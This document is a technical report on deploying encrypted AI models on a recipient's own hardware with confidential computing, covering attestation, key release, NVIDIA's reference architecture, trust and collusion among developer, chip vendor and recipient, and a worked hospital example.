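# Trust among developer, hardware vendor and recipient when AI models run sealed on the recipient's hardware

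## Sealed deployment and the parties to it

A sealed deployment puts an encrypted AI model on the recipient's machines, so that the recipient can send it questions and receive answers but cannot read the model. The encryption mainly protects the weights, the billions of numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone with a readable copy of the weights can run, copy or alter the model. A sealed deployment has three main parties. The developer owns the weights and supplies the software that runs them. The recipient owns or operates the machine, and the model processes the recipient's data. The hardware vendor makes the processor or the graphics chip (GPU), and the protection depends on the vendor's keys and firmware.

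### Three ways to supply a model

Most organisations use large models as a hosted service. The model runs in a data centre that the developer owns or rents, and the customer sends prompts over the network. The developer keeps the weights private but can see the customer's data. Encryption on disk and in transit does not prevent this. As Kerner (2026) points out in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*, that protection ends when the model processes a prompt, which then sits in memory as plain text. The law forbids sending some data outside the organisation at all.

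If the developer instead releases the weights for download, the recipient runs the model on its own hardware and its data stays there. The developer, however, cannot charge per query or take the copy back.

Sealed deployment aims to protect both the developer and the recipient. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI GPUs, compares the options in a short table: a hosted service protects the developer's intellectual property, open weights protect the recipient's privacy, and "confidential computing", the industry's term for the technique behind sealed deployment, protects both. NVIDIA sells the third option, and it heavily qualifies that claim elsewhere in its own documentation. It also cites cost as a simpler reason for recipients to want sealed deployment, since a company that runs a great many queries would rather budget for hardware than pay by usage.

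The same hardware can also improve a hosted service, which causes some confusion. Model Vault, from the Canadian developer Cohere, gives each customer a separate installation and uses confidential computing, which Cohere says prevents both it and the cloud company from seeing the data. Cohere plans to publish the full serving software so that outside auditors can examine it, Kerner reports. Such a product addresses the customer's worry about its data but does not by itself give the customer possession of the machine. A buyer comparing products should first ask who will hold the machine.

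### What the hardware does

The administrator of an ordinary server can read everything on it. The operating system manages the memory of every program. Where several virtual machines (software imitations of a whole computer) share a server, a program beneath them called the hypervisor manages their memory. An administrator who controls either one can copy a model out of memory, however well encrypted it was on arrival, because the model must be unencrypted there to run. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper from a security company and an AI developer, describes methods for computing on data that stays encrypted throughout as too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need.

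A trusted execution environment (TEE) moves the protection into the processor. The chip sets aside an area of memory, encrypts its contents, and blocks the operating system and the hypervisor from reading or changing them. It also disables debugging tools such as breakpoints and traces, which could otherwise bypass this protection. Early TEEs protected only part of a single program. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, the two technologies in current server processors, protect an entire virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine.

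A remote developer also needs to know whether the machine has a TEE and what software is running inside it, which memory secrecy alone does not show. At startup, the hardware measures the firmware and software that the machine loads by computing a hash, a short string that changes if even one bit of the input changes. The hardware then signs a report of these measurements with an attestation key, a private key backed by the vendor's certificates. The signed report is called an attestation. A checker compares its measurements with reference values, the hashes that approved software should produce.

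A match shows that a genuine chip produced the report and that the machine loaded the approved software, but not that the software should have been approved. A program with a serious flaw or a back door still passes attestation whenever its hash is the expected one.

Large models do most of their arithmetic on GPUs, which are separate devices from the main processor (CPU), so weights, prompts and answers all travel between the two. If a TEE covered only the CPU, it would pass the weights in readable form to a device outside its protection. An administrator could also exploit the GPU's own memory dumps and performance counters. NVIDIA's design therefore requires the attestation to cover the GPU as well.

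Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which a protected GPU could be enough without a TEE on the CPU. The weights stay encrypted all the way to the GPU, only the GPU can obtain the key, and the CPU forwards data that it cannot read. In their alternative design, software on the CPU decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the GPU, so the CPU needs a TEE too. NVIDIA's products pair a protected GPU with a CPU TEE, and NVIDIA lists a CPU with SEV-SNP or TDX among the requirements for its protected-GPU software.

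A sealed deployment proceeds roughly as follows. The developer encrypts the weights with a model key, packages an operating system and the inference software into a guest image, and records the image's measurement as a reference value. The recipient's machine receives the encrypted weights and the image, and starts the image as a confidential virtual machine, which the CPU measures during startup. Software inside the virtual machine collects signed reports from the CPU and the GPU and sends them to a verifier. If the reports pass, a key-release service sends the model key into the protected memory, an exchange that NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* breaks down into seven steps. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights, loads them onto the GPUs and begins to accept prompts. If everything works as intended, no readable copy of the weights is ever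 stored on the recipient's disks or in memory that the recipient's administrators can access.

### Who takes part

Pattern Labs and Anthropic count three parties to confidential inference: the model owner, the data owner, and a service provider that runs the computers. In the cloud these are usually three separate organisations. In a sealed deployment, the recipient usually both owns the data and runs the computers. The developer therefore has to keep the weights from a party that, unlike a cloud customer, has the machine in its own building and can open the case at any time.

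The research institute RAND, in its report on securing model weights, strongly recommends confidential computing for models whose theft would be dangerous enough to call for its two highest security levels. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, one of RAND's conditions is that the TEE include protection against physical attack. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which sets out what the virtual-machine design defends against, lists physical attack as something the design does not cover, so the design alone does not meet this condition.

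Real systems also involve several supporting companies. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes one complete machine, a Dell server with two AMD processors and eight NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPUs that have about 760 GiB of memory in total. Fortanix, a security company, provides the attestation and key services, and Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, provides the host software.

| Role | Task | In the machine NVIDIA describes |
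|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Makes the chips and holds the keys behind their attestation | AMD for the CPU, NVIDIA for the GPU |
| Verifier | Checks attestation reports against reference values and policy | Fortanix Confidential Computing Manager |
| Key-release authority | Runs the service that hands over the model key after a successful check | Whoever operates Fortanix Data Security Manager, under a key policy that the developer controls |
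| Platform operator | Runs the host, storage and network, and keeps the service available | The recipient's own staff or a contractor |
| Software provider | Supplies the attestation client and the tools for measurement and key release | Fortanix, with NVIDIA components |

One company can hold several of these roles. Fortanix offers its services either from its own cloud, which makes the software provider the key-release authority as well, or as an installation that the customer manages. NVIDIA says a software provider should not hold production model keys unless the parties have agreed that it runs a trusted key-release service. It leaves the parties to name who owns each domain in each deployment. They have to settle this early, because whoever can change the release policy can change which software receives the key.

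The guest image deserves the same attention. NVIDIA's division of labour makes the developer responsible for the image's contents and for hardening it against attack. The recipient therefore runs someone else's virtual machine on its own premises, and its administrators cannot inspect that machine while it runs. NVIDIA suggests that the parties agree in advance on signed software, permitted network connections and logging rules, and adds that high-assurance deployments may still need a source code review.

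NVIDIA's table of who trusts whom lists seven parties, down to the application developer and the end user, with the controls and limits for each. It has no row for AMD, Intel or NVIDIA itself as chip makers, although every other row depends on their keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the service provider responsible for guaranteeing that nobody has compromised the hardware's root of trust (the hardware and keys that every later check relies on). That is reasonable for a cloud company with its own security hardware, such as Amazon with its Nitro System. But a recipient that has bought a server from Dell cannot guarantee anything about AMD's or NVIDIA's private keys, so both the recipient and the developer have to take the chip makers' word that the keys are safe.

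### From MLCapsule to the products of 2026

The idea of sealed deployment predates today's large language models. *MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018; formally published in 2021) proposed running a provider's model on the client's machine while leaving the provider as much control as it has over a hosted service. The paper dealt with image classifiers and aimed to protect the provider from commercial losses, since clients could steal the model or stop paying per query.

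They built a prototype on a desktop computer with SGX, Intel's earlier form of TEE, which protects part of a program. The weights of each layer of the network arrived encrypted. Code inside the TEE copied them in, decrypted them, did the layer's arithmetic and freed the memory. SGX left only 90 MB for applications, but a single layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needed 64 MB for the weights and another 64 MB for the encrypted copy. That layer took a second to run until the team switched to decrypting in pieces of 2 MB, which cut the time to about a tenth of a second. Protection slowed whole networks moderately. VGG-16, a standard image classifier, took 1,145 milliseconds with protection and 736 without, while the smaller MobileNet took 427 with protection and 197 without.

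Hanzlik and colleagues also defined secrecy for a sealed model as meaning that an attacker who holds the local deployment can do no more than they could with query access to a hosted service. They proved that MLCapsule meets this standard, provided that the encryption is sound and nobody can forge the hardware's attestations. The definition is also useful for judging later products because it shows what sealing does not prevent. The holder of a sealed copy can still try to imitate the model by asking it a great many questions, as a customer of a hosted service can. The assumption about the hardware was already doubtful, and Hanzlik and colleagues warned against using the SGX chips of the day because other researchers had found an attack that compromised the whole system.

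The protected space has grown since then. The machine in NVIDIA's reference implementation has more than eight thousand times the memory that SGX left for applications in 2018, and NVIDIA measures inference at up to 98% of unprotected speed. That speed is a vendor's best case, but most uses could tolerate a much slower one.

NVIDIA now offers the technique in three deployment modes. They differ in how they package the software and, less obviously, in who runs it.

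With confidential virtual machines, the recipient or its contractor runs the host, and the model runs in a guest image like the one described above. NVIDIA has published a full reference architecture for this mode on self-hosted machines, last updated on 1 June 2026. The second mode, confidential containers, is for organisations that manage their software with Kubernetes, a system for running packaged applications across many servers. It runs each group of containers in its own small virtual machine, so applications don't need to be rewritten. NVIDIA also has a reference architecture for this mode.

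Confidential Bare Metal is the newest mode and gives the developer the most control. It removes the recipient's virtual-machine layer and dedicates a whole server to the model. NVIDIA says on its product page that AI labs "operate and verify the environment themselves". According to Jiemian News' *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), the mode launched on 21 October 2026 and lets developers manage their own software stack on the servers. The recipient owns the server and supplies the building and power, but the developer runs it. The recipient therefore has little control over the machine and more reason to ask what its software does.

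A recipient can obtain the components for the virtual-machine mode. NVIDIA has released the GPU software and lists the H100, H200, B200 and RTX PRO 6000 among the supported GPUs. However, the standard packages of Ubuntu 24.04, a long-term release that many companies use, lack the full host-side support for both AMD's and Intel's TEEs, so an operator must add special builds or move to a newer version.

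Fewer finished products include a leading proprietary model, and Google's Gemini is the furthest along. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* reports that Gemini is generally available on Google Distributed Cloud, Google's system for running its cloud services on a customer's premises, in a version with no outside network connection. A connected version was in preview. Early users included several Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI. However, Buck's *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* reports that the version on NVIDIA's protected Blackwell GPUs was still in preview in April 2026, and in May NVIDIA also described Gemini on Dell servers as in preview. A prospective recipient should ask Google which hardware the general release covers and whether its protection includes the GPU.

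"On premises" can also mean the provider's own premises. In a press release carried by StorageNewsletter, *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud* (2026), the cloud company Cirrascale offers Gemini "on-premises" in its own data centres. Its customers do not hold the machine, so their position is closer to that of a cloud customer.

SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, is less far along. Dell Technologies (2026) announced in May that organisations could deploy Grok fully on their own premises or in a hybrid arrangement. It gave no date for Grok, saying only that its AI solutions would become available "throughout 2026". NVIDIA wrote at the same time that SpaceXAI "will" bring its models to Dell's systems under confidential computing. NVIDIA's product page now uses the present tense and lists the project among its success stories, but names no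 customer that runs it.

Cohere already sells Model Vault, but Jiemian News reports only that Cohere plans to integrate the bare-metal mode into it.

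## Who must trust whom, and for what

The developer, the recipient and the vendor each depend on the other two, which makes six relations. Before signing anything, the developer and the recipient should write down, for each relation, what the trusting party could lose, what the trusted party could do from its position, which controls limit it, and who operates those controls. A firewall that the developer manages, for example, does little to protect the recipient from the developer.

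The following table covers a typical sealed deployment, in which the developer supplies the guest image and the recipient runs the machine.

| Relation | Asset at risk | What the trusted party could do | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer trusts vendor | Weights | Sign a false attestation or issue flawed firmware, so that an unprotected machine receives the model key | Independent reviews of the hardware, revocation of bad certificates, the developer's own log of key releases |
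| Developer trusts recipient | Weights | Tamper with the machine physically, postpone security updates, or imitate the model by querying it on a large scale | Attestation before each key release, minimum firmware versions, query limits, contract terms on physical security and disposal |
| Recipient trusts vendor | Prompts and answers, continued service | Vouch for software that differs from what the recipient reviewed, or revoke certificates that the machine needs | Independent reviews, a local copy of the vendor's reference data, the recipient's own firewall |
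| Recipient trusts developer | Prompts and answers, host and network, continued service | Supply an image that records data, sends it out or attacks the host, or withhold the model key | The recipient's own firewall, code review, isolation of the virtual machine, contract terms on key release |
| Vendor trusts developer | Licence fees, reputation | Under-report commercial use, or pass on outdated attestation results | Licence terms, audits |
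| Vendor trusts recipient | Credibility of its attestations | Extract an attestation key from a chip and forge reports with it | The chip's physical defences, revocation |

Hardware provides most of the weights' protection against the recipient. It does much less to protect the recipient's data from the developer, because the developer's software must read every prompt to answer it. The recipient's other systems are also at risk. NVIDIA acknowledges that whoever runs the infrastructure cannot assume a supplied workload is harmless, since it might contain malicious code or break out onto the host.

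Neither the developer nor the recipient has much control over the vendor. The Confidential Computing Consortium is an industry group of hardware and software companies. Its *Expectations of Ecosystem Participants* (2025) states that vendors should publish patches along with the matching reference values, address vulnerabilities promptly, and submit their products to outside security reviews. A buyer can enforce these expectations only if a contract repeats them.

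The consortium lists no duties towards vendors, who protect themselves through licences. Under NVIDIA's terms for confidential computing, last modified in September 2026, a customer that builds a product on the technology "assumes any and all liability" for that product. In a sealed deployment, this customer is usually the developer. The developer must keep usage records that NVIDIA can audit, and if it stores NVIDIA's attestation results for its users, it must tell them promptly when NVIDIA revokes one. One clause helps the recipient by forbidding the developer to stop its users from using NVIDIA's attestation tools directly.

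The consortium expects the hardware's owner to install patches on time, configure the machine securely, guard it physically and dispose of it safely. In a sealed deployment, that owner is the recipient, whom the developer wants to prevent from accessing the weights.

The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, doubts that hardware alone can bridge this gap. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) concludes that the technology is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. ANSSI recommends that users who face such an administrator move to a provider they trust or to their own physically secured hardware. The paper is about cloud customers and their data, but its reasoning applies equally to weights. By that standard, the recipient of a sealed model is right to keep its data on its own machine, while the developer is going against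 ANSSI's advice by putting its weights on a machine the recipient controls. ANSSI still values the technology as an extra layer of defence, which may be enough for a model whose theft would cost the developer some revenue but is a poor basis for handing over one whose theft would be dangerous.

### NVIDIA's division of responsibility

NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture for confidential virtual machines divides the work among seven parties. In condensed form, NVIDIA assigns them as follows.

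| Party | Controls | Trusted for | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider (the developer) | Weights, guest image, key-release policy | Defining the approved workload, protecting the model | The recipient's infrastructure, stored data and operational logs |
| Enterprise data owner (the recipient) | Data policy, approved users, retention | Deciding which data may enter and what the logs may keep | Readable weights, model keys, model internals |
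| Platform operator | Host, firmware updates, network, storage, monitoring | Availability and correct launch | Readable weights, model keys, decrypted memory |
| Software provider | Attestation client, measurement tools, guest startup code | Correct implementation, patches, enforcement of key release | Production model keys, unless it runs a trusted key-release service |
| Application developer | Gateway, prompt handling, authorisation | Following the recipient's data policy | Model keys, readable weights |
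| Key-release authority | Reference values, verifier policy, key-release policy | Correct enforcement and audit | Administration of the host or virtual machine, by default |
| End user | Prompts, files and other inputs | Supplying authorised inputs | Model internals, administrative control |

The restrictions in the last column protect the developer more thoroughly than the recipient. Most rows bar a party from the weights, the keys or the model's internals, but the developer's row does not mention prompts and answers. NVIDIA's version for confidential containers is slightly stricter, because it bars the software provider from the recipient's data unless a contract allows it, and relies on the platform operator to keep sensitive content out of the logs. It does not change the developer's position on prompts. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the virtual-machine architecture states that the model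 provider "does not see the inputs or outputs". The image itself has access to all of them, but the statement is true of the developer's staff as long as the image sends nothing back to them.

A developer should also check who enters the reference values, because these values determine which software can obtain the key. In the virtual-machine architecture, the developer defines the approved measurements and the key-release authority maintains the values. For containers, NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* has the software provider and the platform operator register the values. A recipient that operates its own platform would therefore help enter the values that the developer uses to check it. The developer can keep the recipient from adding unapproved values by requiring the verifier to accept only values the developer has signed.

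NVIDIA states that the design does not cover the following threats. A malicious guest image from the developer and payload logging by the application endanger the recipient's data. Physical attacks and side channels (indirect clues, such as timing, from which an observer can work out secrets) mainly endanger the weights, because the recipient holds the machine and already has its own data. Vulnerable inference code or a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service could expose either party's secrets.

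The last exclusion on NVIDIA's list is denial of service. The platform operator can always switch off the machine, block its network or refuse to start the virtual machine. This matters if a contractor runs the platform, but much less if the recipient does. For a recipient that runs its own platform, the greater risk is that the developer or the key service will withhold the model key after a restart. NVIDIA does not list this risk.

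NVIDIA's documents differ on which physical attacks are covered. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says the GPU's protection addresses "basic physical attacks", such as using a device to read data from the connection between CPU and GPU, and excludes only sophisticated ones. The reference architecture, which covers the whole machine, excludes physical attacks without distinguishing basic from sophisticated ones, so a developer should plan for no protection against either kind.

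Sales material tends to omit such limits. Fortanix, which supplies the key service in NVIDIA's reference machine, writes that the boundary protecting the weights also prevents the developer's software from accessing or sending out the recipient's data, and that "the proof runs in both directions". NVIDIA contradicts this by excluding malicious images from the threats its design covers, since a harmful image passes attestation once its hash is approved.

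Even an honest developer can leak data by accident. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Governance* (2025) warns that ordinary software moved unchanged into a TEE may reveal secrets through its logs, performance metrics or network traffic. The consortium requires developers to check all outputs for such leaks, but the recipient must trust the developer to have done so.

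### Separate protection for the weights and the data

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's 2025 white paper assumes less trust than NVIDIA's tables do. An attacker may control every machine, network and storage system outside the TEE, through hacking or an insider. Each party also treats the others as attackers when its own secrets are at stake. The platform operator, which is trusted in NVIDIA's tables to launch the virtual machine correctly, would not be trusted to do so under these assumptions.

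The paper separates model confidentiality from data confidentiality, and a system can provide either without the other. Model confidentiality means that only the approved inference software can use the weights. Data confidentiality means that the data owner has something like an end-to-end encrypted channel to the model, so nobody in between can read or change the messages.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic set stricter requirements for the model owner's ability to verify than for the data owner's. The model owner must be able to confirm which software receives the weights and to audit where the weights go. They describe the equivalent ability for the data owner as beneficial but optional. Without it, they note, the data may still be safe, but the data owner must explicitly trust the model owner. A product can therefore meet their description of confidential inference even if the recipient cannot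 check the developer's claims about data protection. A recipient should ask the seller whether the product protects the weights, the data or both, and whether the data protection includes the right to audit.

In their paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also disagree with NVIDIA about who may build the guest image. They argue that if one party controls the build, the others cannot be sure what it has added, even when they have read the source code. NVIDIA has the developer build the image. According to NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle*, the image should give administrators no interactive access, and the parties approve any emergency access separately. The recipient should find out whether such access exists, since it would let someone into a machine that holds readable prompts.

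Pattern Labs and Anthropic also distinguish systemic risks, such as flaws in the chips or the cryptography, from risks that a particular implementation introduces, such as a badly written key policy. This distinction is useful in negotiations because the developer and recipient can assign each introduced risk to whichever of them can fix it. Neither can fix a flaw in an AMD processor, so for systemic risks they need to agree how quickly to patch and whether the model keeps running until a patch arrives.

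### A hospital with one eight-GPU server

Suppose a hospital wants a proprietary model to summarise patient records that must stay on its premises. It buys the Dell server used in NVIDIA's reference implementation. The developer supplies the encrypted weights and the guest image, and runs the key-release service. The hospital's staff run the host and the network. AMD and NVIDIA are both hardware vendors.

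NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* gives the settings for this server. Each confidential virtual machine gets one GPU, so the hospital can run up to eight separate copies of the model. Each copy must fit in about 95 GiB, an eighth of the total GPU memory, and each virtual machine must obtain the model key.

A larger model would need several GPUs in one virtual machine, and therefore a different server. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that data passing between the GPUs is encrypted on NVIDIA's Blackwell generation but not on the older Hopper generation. A developer worried about someone opening the case at the hospital has good reason to insist on Blackwell.

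Requests from doctors reach the model through an approved gateway. The guest image has no remote login and no administrator's command line. Under the profile, the firewall blocks all its outbound connections except those to the key service, the registry that stores software and encrypted models, and an NVIDIA service that supplies data for checking attestations. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* makes the platform operator and its security team responsible for the firewall rules, so in this example the hospital controls them. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* allows the logs to contain error types, request numbers and policy versions, but not prompts, answers, keys or model data.

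The developer mainly fears a hospital administrator or an intruder in the server room, while the hospital mainly fears that the image will send patient records out through one of the permitted connections. These connections are encrypted, so the firewall can check where the traffic goes but not what it contains. The developer runs the key service and may well run the registry too, so even a strict firewall leaves a path from the patient records to the developer. The hospital can narrow that path by hosting the registry itself. If it also used software from NVIDIA to keep a local copy of the company's attestation data, the key service would be the only outside connection left.

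The acceptance tests in NVIDIA's profile for this server require the virtual machine to start, pass attestation, receive a test key and answer requests. The same appendix in NVIDIA's container architecture adds tests in which the system must fail safely, including when the guest image has been modified, when the GPU's protection is switched off and when an administrator tries to open a command line inside the container. None of these tests checks whether the guest can send data to an unapproved address. The hospital should add that test itself, using a trial image built to try it.

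If records leaked, the hospital could expect little compensation from NVIDIA. In the notice in Nertney and Mandakolathur's paper, NVIDIA does not warrant that its products are suitable for medical equipment and disclaims liability for such use. A server that summarises records may not count as medical equipment, but under the licence terms NVIDIA's customer is already liable for the finished product. The hospital therefore needs the developer to accept that liability in the contract between them.

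### When two parties work together

The six-way table assumes each party acts alone. This assumption matters because, as ANSSI points out, a cloud customer can avoid trusting the host only if the host does not collude with the chip's manufacturer. Three combinations of colluding parties matter most in a sealed deployment.

If the vendor colludes with the developer, the recipient's data is exposed. The developer already writes the software that reads the prompts. With a false attestation from the vendor, the developer could run a different version from the one the hospital reviewed, and every check would still pass. The hospital's firewall would still work because neither company controls it, but the standard settings permit connections to the developer's key service and to NVIDIA, and so to both colluding parties. This gives the hospital a second reason to keep local copies of whatever it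 can.

If a vendor colludes with the recipient, the weights are exposed, because the developer knows about the machine only from reports that vendors sign. A false report from the CPU maker could get the model key released into an unprotected virtual machine. A false report from the GPU maker could lead a genuine virtual machine to send the weights to a fake GPU. Either false report would be enough to expose the weights, so the developer has to trust both vendors and can't use one to check the other.

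The vendor need not take part willingly. ANSSI puts in the same category anyone who can copy the private keys stored in the chips or coerce a supplier. A hospital is unlikely to be able to do either, but a government might, so a developer that sells to a foreign ministry should take the possibility more seriously. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the model key and, for particularly risky models, keeping the key service offline except when a machine has to load the weights. These measures give an attacker fewer opportunities, but the model is lost if the service releases the key to an attacker even once.

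If the developer colludes with whoever administers key release, they can approve a new image and release the key to it without asking the recipient hospital, which then loses its say over which software handles its data. The hospital's staff start the virtual machine, so they could notice a changed image by comparing its hash. But, as ANSSI explains, a small approved image can load further code from encrypted storage after startup, and the initial measurement does not cover that code. The administrator could also withhold the key or falsify the record of earlier releases.

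In the hospital example, this collusion requires no secret agreement, because the developer runs the key service. The developer has a sound reason to run it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that any other host restrained only by software rules could use the service to decrypt the weights. The arrangement that best protects the weights therefore leaves the hospital without an independent check on key release. An outside company could run the service, but the developer and the hospital would both have to trust it, and a failure at that company could stop the hospital's model from restarting.

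Good records reduce the problem. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Verifier Governance* (2025) compares a compromised verifier to a compromised certificate authority, which vouches for websites' identities. It requires tamper-evident logs showing who approved each policy change and which policy governed each decision. The hospital should ask for direct access to these logs. It should also ask to approve each new reference value before it takes effect, because a log would reveal an unapproved image only after that image had read patient records.

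## How the developer checks a machine before releasing the key

The developer cannot undo a mistaken key release, so it has to finish all its checks first, on a machine its staff may never have seen.

### From guest image to released key

The following steps combine NVIDIA's flow for confidential virtual machines with the separate checks that a verifier makes.

1. The developer builds the guest image, signs it and records its measurement. The signature prevents anyone from passing off an altered image as the developer's.

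2. The developer encrypts the weights with the model key. The files can then sit on the recipient's disks, and a thief who copies them gets nothing usable.

3. The developer writes a release policy, which lists the measurements, firmware versions and settings it will accept, and loads the policy and the model key into the key service. Without a policy, a genuine machine with its debugging tools switched on could obtain the key.

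4. The platform operator prepares the firmware, turns on the CPU's and GPU's protection, and launches the image. The operator could launch a different image, but the CPU measures whatever it starts, so the substitution would show in the report.

5. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and the machine has to include it in its evidence. This blocks replay, in which an attacker records a good report and presents it again after changing the machine.

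6. Software in the virtual machine collects signed reports from the CPU and the GPU. Requiring both stops the operator from pairing a protected CPU with an unprotected GPU.

7. The verifier follows the chain of certificates from each report back to the vendor. On an Intel machine, a key specific to the processor certifies the attestation key, and Intel's root certificate stands behind the processor's key. Software that imitates a protected chip cannot produce such a chain, although an attacker who has extracted a real attestation key can.

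8. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values. This catches altered images, unapproved firmware and disabled security features.

9. The verifier asks the vendors whether they have revoked any of the certificates. For GPUs, NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes an online service that answers in real time. This step shuts out chips that a vendor knows to be compromised, which could pass every earlier check.

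10. The verifier ties the result to an encrypted channel. The virtual machine generates a new pair of encryption keys and puts a hash of the public one in its CPU report. The key service then encrypts the model key so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it. This blocks relaying, in which an unprotected machine passes the verifier's challenge to a genuine machine, forwards the genuine reports and waits for the model key.

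11. If every check succeeds, the key service sends the model key and logs the release. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* makes refusal mandatory whenever the evidence, reference values, policy or supporting data do not match. The service should also refuse when a check cannot finish, since an attacker could otherwise obtain the key by cutting off the revocation service.

In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security company CENSUS tested the attestation steps on a Google Cloud server with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The checks generally worked as intended, but predicting the measurements took some effort. CENSUS built its own Ubuntu image and calculated one of the startup measurements exactly. It did not calculate another, which is harder to reproduce because it varies with events during startup. A developer who cannot calculate a reference value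 has to copy it from a trial run and trust that the trial machine was sound.

A measurement can also leave out the program that requests the key. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that two different programs on one of the company's servers produce the same report, because the hardware measures only what the server loads at launch. If the key service relied on that report alone, any program on the server could fetch the model key. Confidential AI therefore added an identity for each program, and its key service refuses even an approved program if it starts with different options. NVIDIA's container mode reduces the problem by giving each group of containers its own virtual machine.

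### Why the GPU's report depends on the CPU's

The GPU's report covers the GPU's own firmware and settings but not the driver, the software on the CPU that loads this firmware and sets up the encrypted link between the two chips. CENSUS points out that a malicious driver could tamper with the link's setup while the GPU continues to report approved firmware. The driver is part of the guest image, so the developer has to rely on the CPU's attestation to detect a changed driver. This works only if the measurement extends to the files on the image's disk. CENSUS suggests doing this with tools such as dm-verity, which checks a disk's contents against known hashes.

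The GPU's report also doesn't show which machine the GPU is in. In CENSUS's test, the client first checked the CPU's report, which contained the hash of a new certificate. It then asked for the GPU's evidence over a connection that used the same certificate. The software in the virtual machine chose the GPU's nonce itself, so the client had to trust that software to provide fresh GPU evidence. The client had verified that software only through the CPU's report.

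Intel (2026) calls attestation of the GPU alone incomplete and recommends a composite check of the CPU and GPU. Its online verifier, Intel Trust Authority, checks the CPU evidence and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. That service compares the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values and returns a signed result. Intel checks the certificate behind NVIDIA's result and includes the result in its own signed result, called a token. One request can cover up to eight GPUs, and the token in Intel's example is valid for five minutes. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no token, so a recipient that restarts its machine needs both companies' online services to be available.

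The developer should compare the token with the original evidence, as CENSUS advises, rather than rely on the token alone. In its own tests, CENSUS found a bug in Intel's service and reported it to Intel. A developer can also check an Intel CPU's report directly, using certificates and revocation lists that Intel publishes. This takes more work but leaves the developer with one fewer online service to trust.

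### A release policy for the hospital's server

The hospital's server has AMD processors and RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. Intel lists only the H100 and B200 GPUs as validated with its service, so the developer would probably choose another verifier, such as the Fortanix one in NVIDIA's reference machine. The table below shows a policy for one of the hospital's eight virtual machines and three reports that the verifier might receive. The hardware requirements follow NVIDIA's profile for this server, and the other values are illustrative.

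| Item | Policy | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest image | Hash begins 7c1e (release 12) | 7c1e | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| CPU protection | SEV-SNP on, debugging off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CPU security firmware | 1.55 or later | 1.55 | 1.55 | **1.54** |
| GPU | One RTX PRO 6000, protection on, debugging off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPU firmware | Matches NVIDIA's reference values | Match | **No match** | Match |
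| Certificates | Valid and unrevoked, back to AMD and NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nonce | The verifier's own, returned within five minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Channel | CPU report contains the hash of the virtual machine's new public key | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decision | Release only if every line passes | **Release** | **Refuse** | **Refuse** |

The policy needs no rule against remote login or an administrator's command line, because the developer removed both from the image and the hash would change if someone put them back. The hash also fixes the version of the GPU driver. NVIDIA's profile allows any driver from version 580 upwards, but the developer should test and approve one exact version at a time. In CENSUS's test, a driver newer than the one in the deployment guide crashed the virtual machine.

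In the second report, the GPU is genuine and its signature is valid, but it runs firmware that the verifier does not recognise. A technician might have fitted a replacement GPU without updating its firmware. In the third report, the hospital has put off a CPU firmware update.

Both failures resemble samples that Intel publishes. In one, the first GPU passes and the second gets the result "comparison-fail", although its signature, nonce and certificates are in order. In the other, both GPUs pass and the overall GPU result is positive, but the CPU's status is "OutOfDate" and the token lists six Intel security advisories. Intel issues a token in both cases and leaves the developer to decide whether to release the key. The policy rules Intel publishes with these samples check only the GPU fields. Intel describes most of them as fragments to combine into a full policy, and a developer who used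 one on its own would release the key to the machine with the outdated CPU.

A strict policy can also stop the hospital's work. If the developer raises the minimum firmware version on the day AMD publishes a patch, every virtual machine that restarts before the hospital installs the patch will fail the check. The policy could accept the previous version for an agreed number of days, except when the patch fixes a flaw that lets an administrator read protected memory.

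Raising the minimum has no immediate effect on a model that is already running. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation typically happens once, at startup. A virtual machine that passed in January and has not restarted may still be running January's firmware in June. To address this, the developer can require regular restarts or repeated attestation.

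### Who runs the verifier and the key service

Anyone who controls the verifier can approve a machine that should fail, and anyone who controls the key service can release the key without a check. The developer and the recipient should therefore treat control of the verifier and the key service as one decision, even though the two are separate components in NVIDIA's container architecture.

If the developer runs the service that checks machines and releases the key, nobody else holds the model key, and the developer can refuse further releases at any time. However, the recipient needs a connection to the developer whenever a virtual machine restarts, so an outage or a contract dispute can keep the model offline. The developer also learns when each machine starts. There is still a good case for the developer running the service at a connected site, because the recipient can be compensated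 for an outage under a contract, but a leaked model cannot be recovered.

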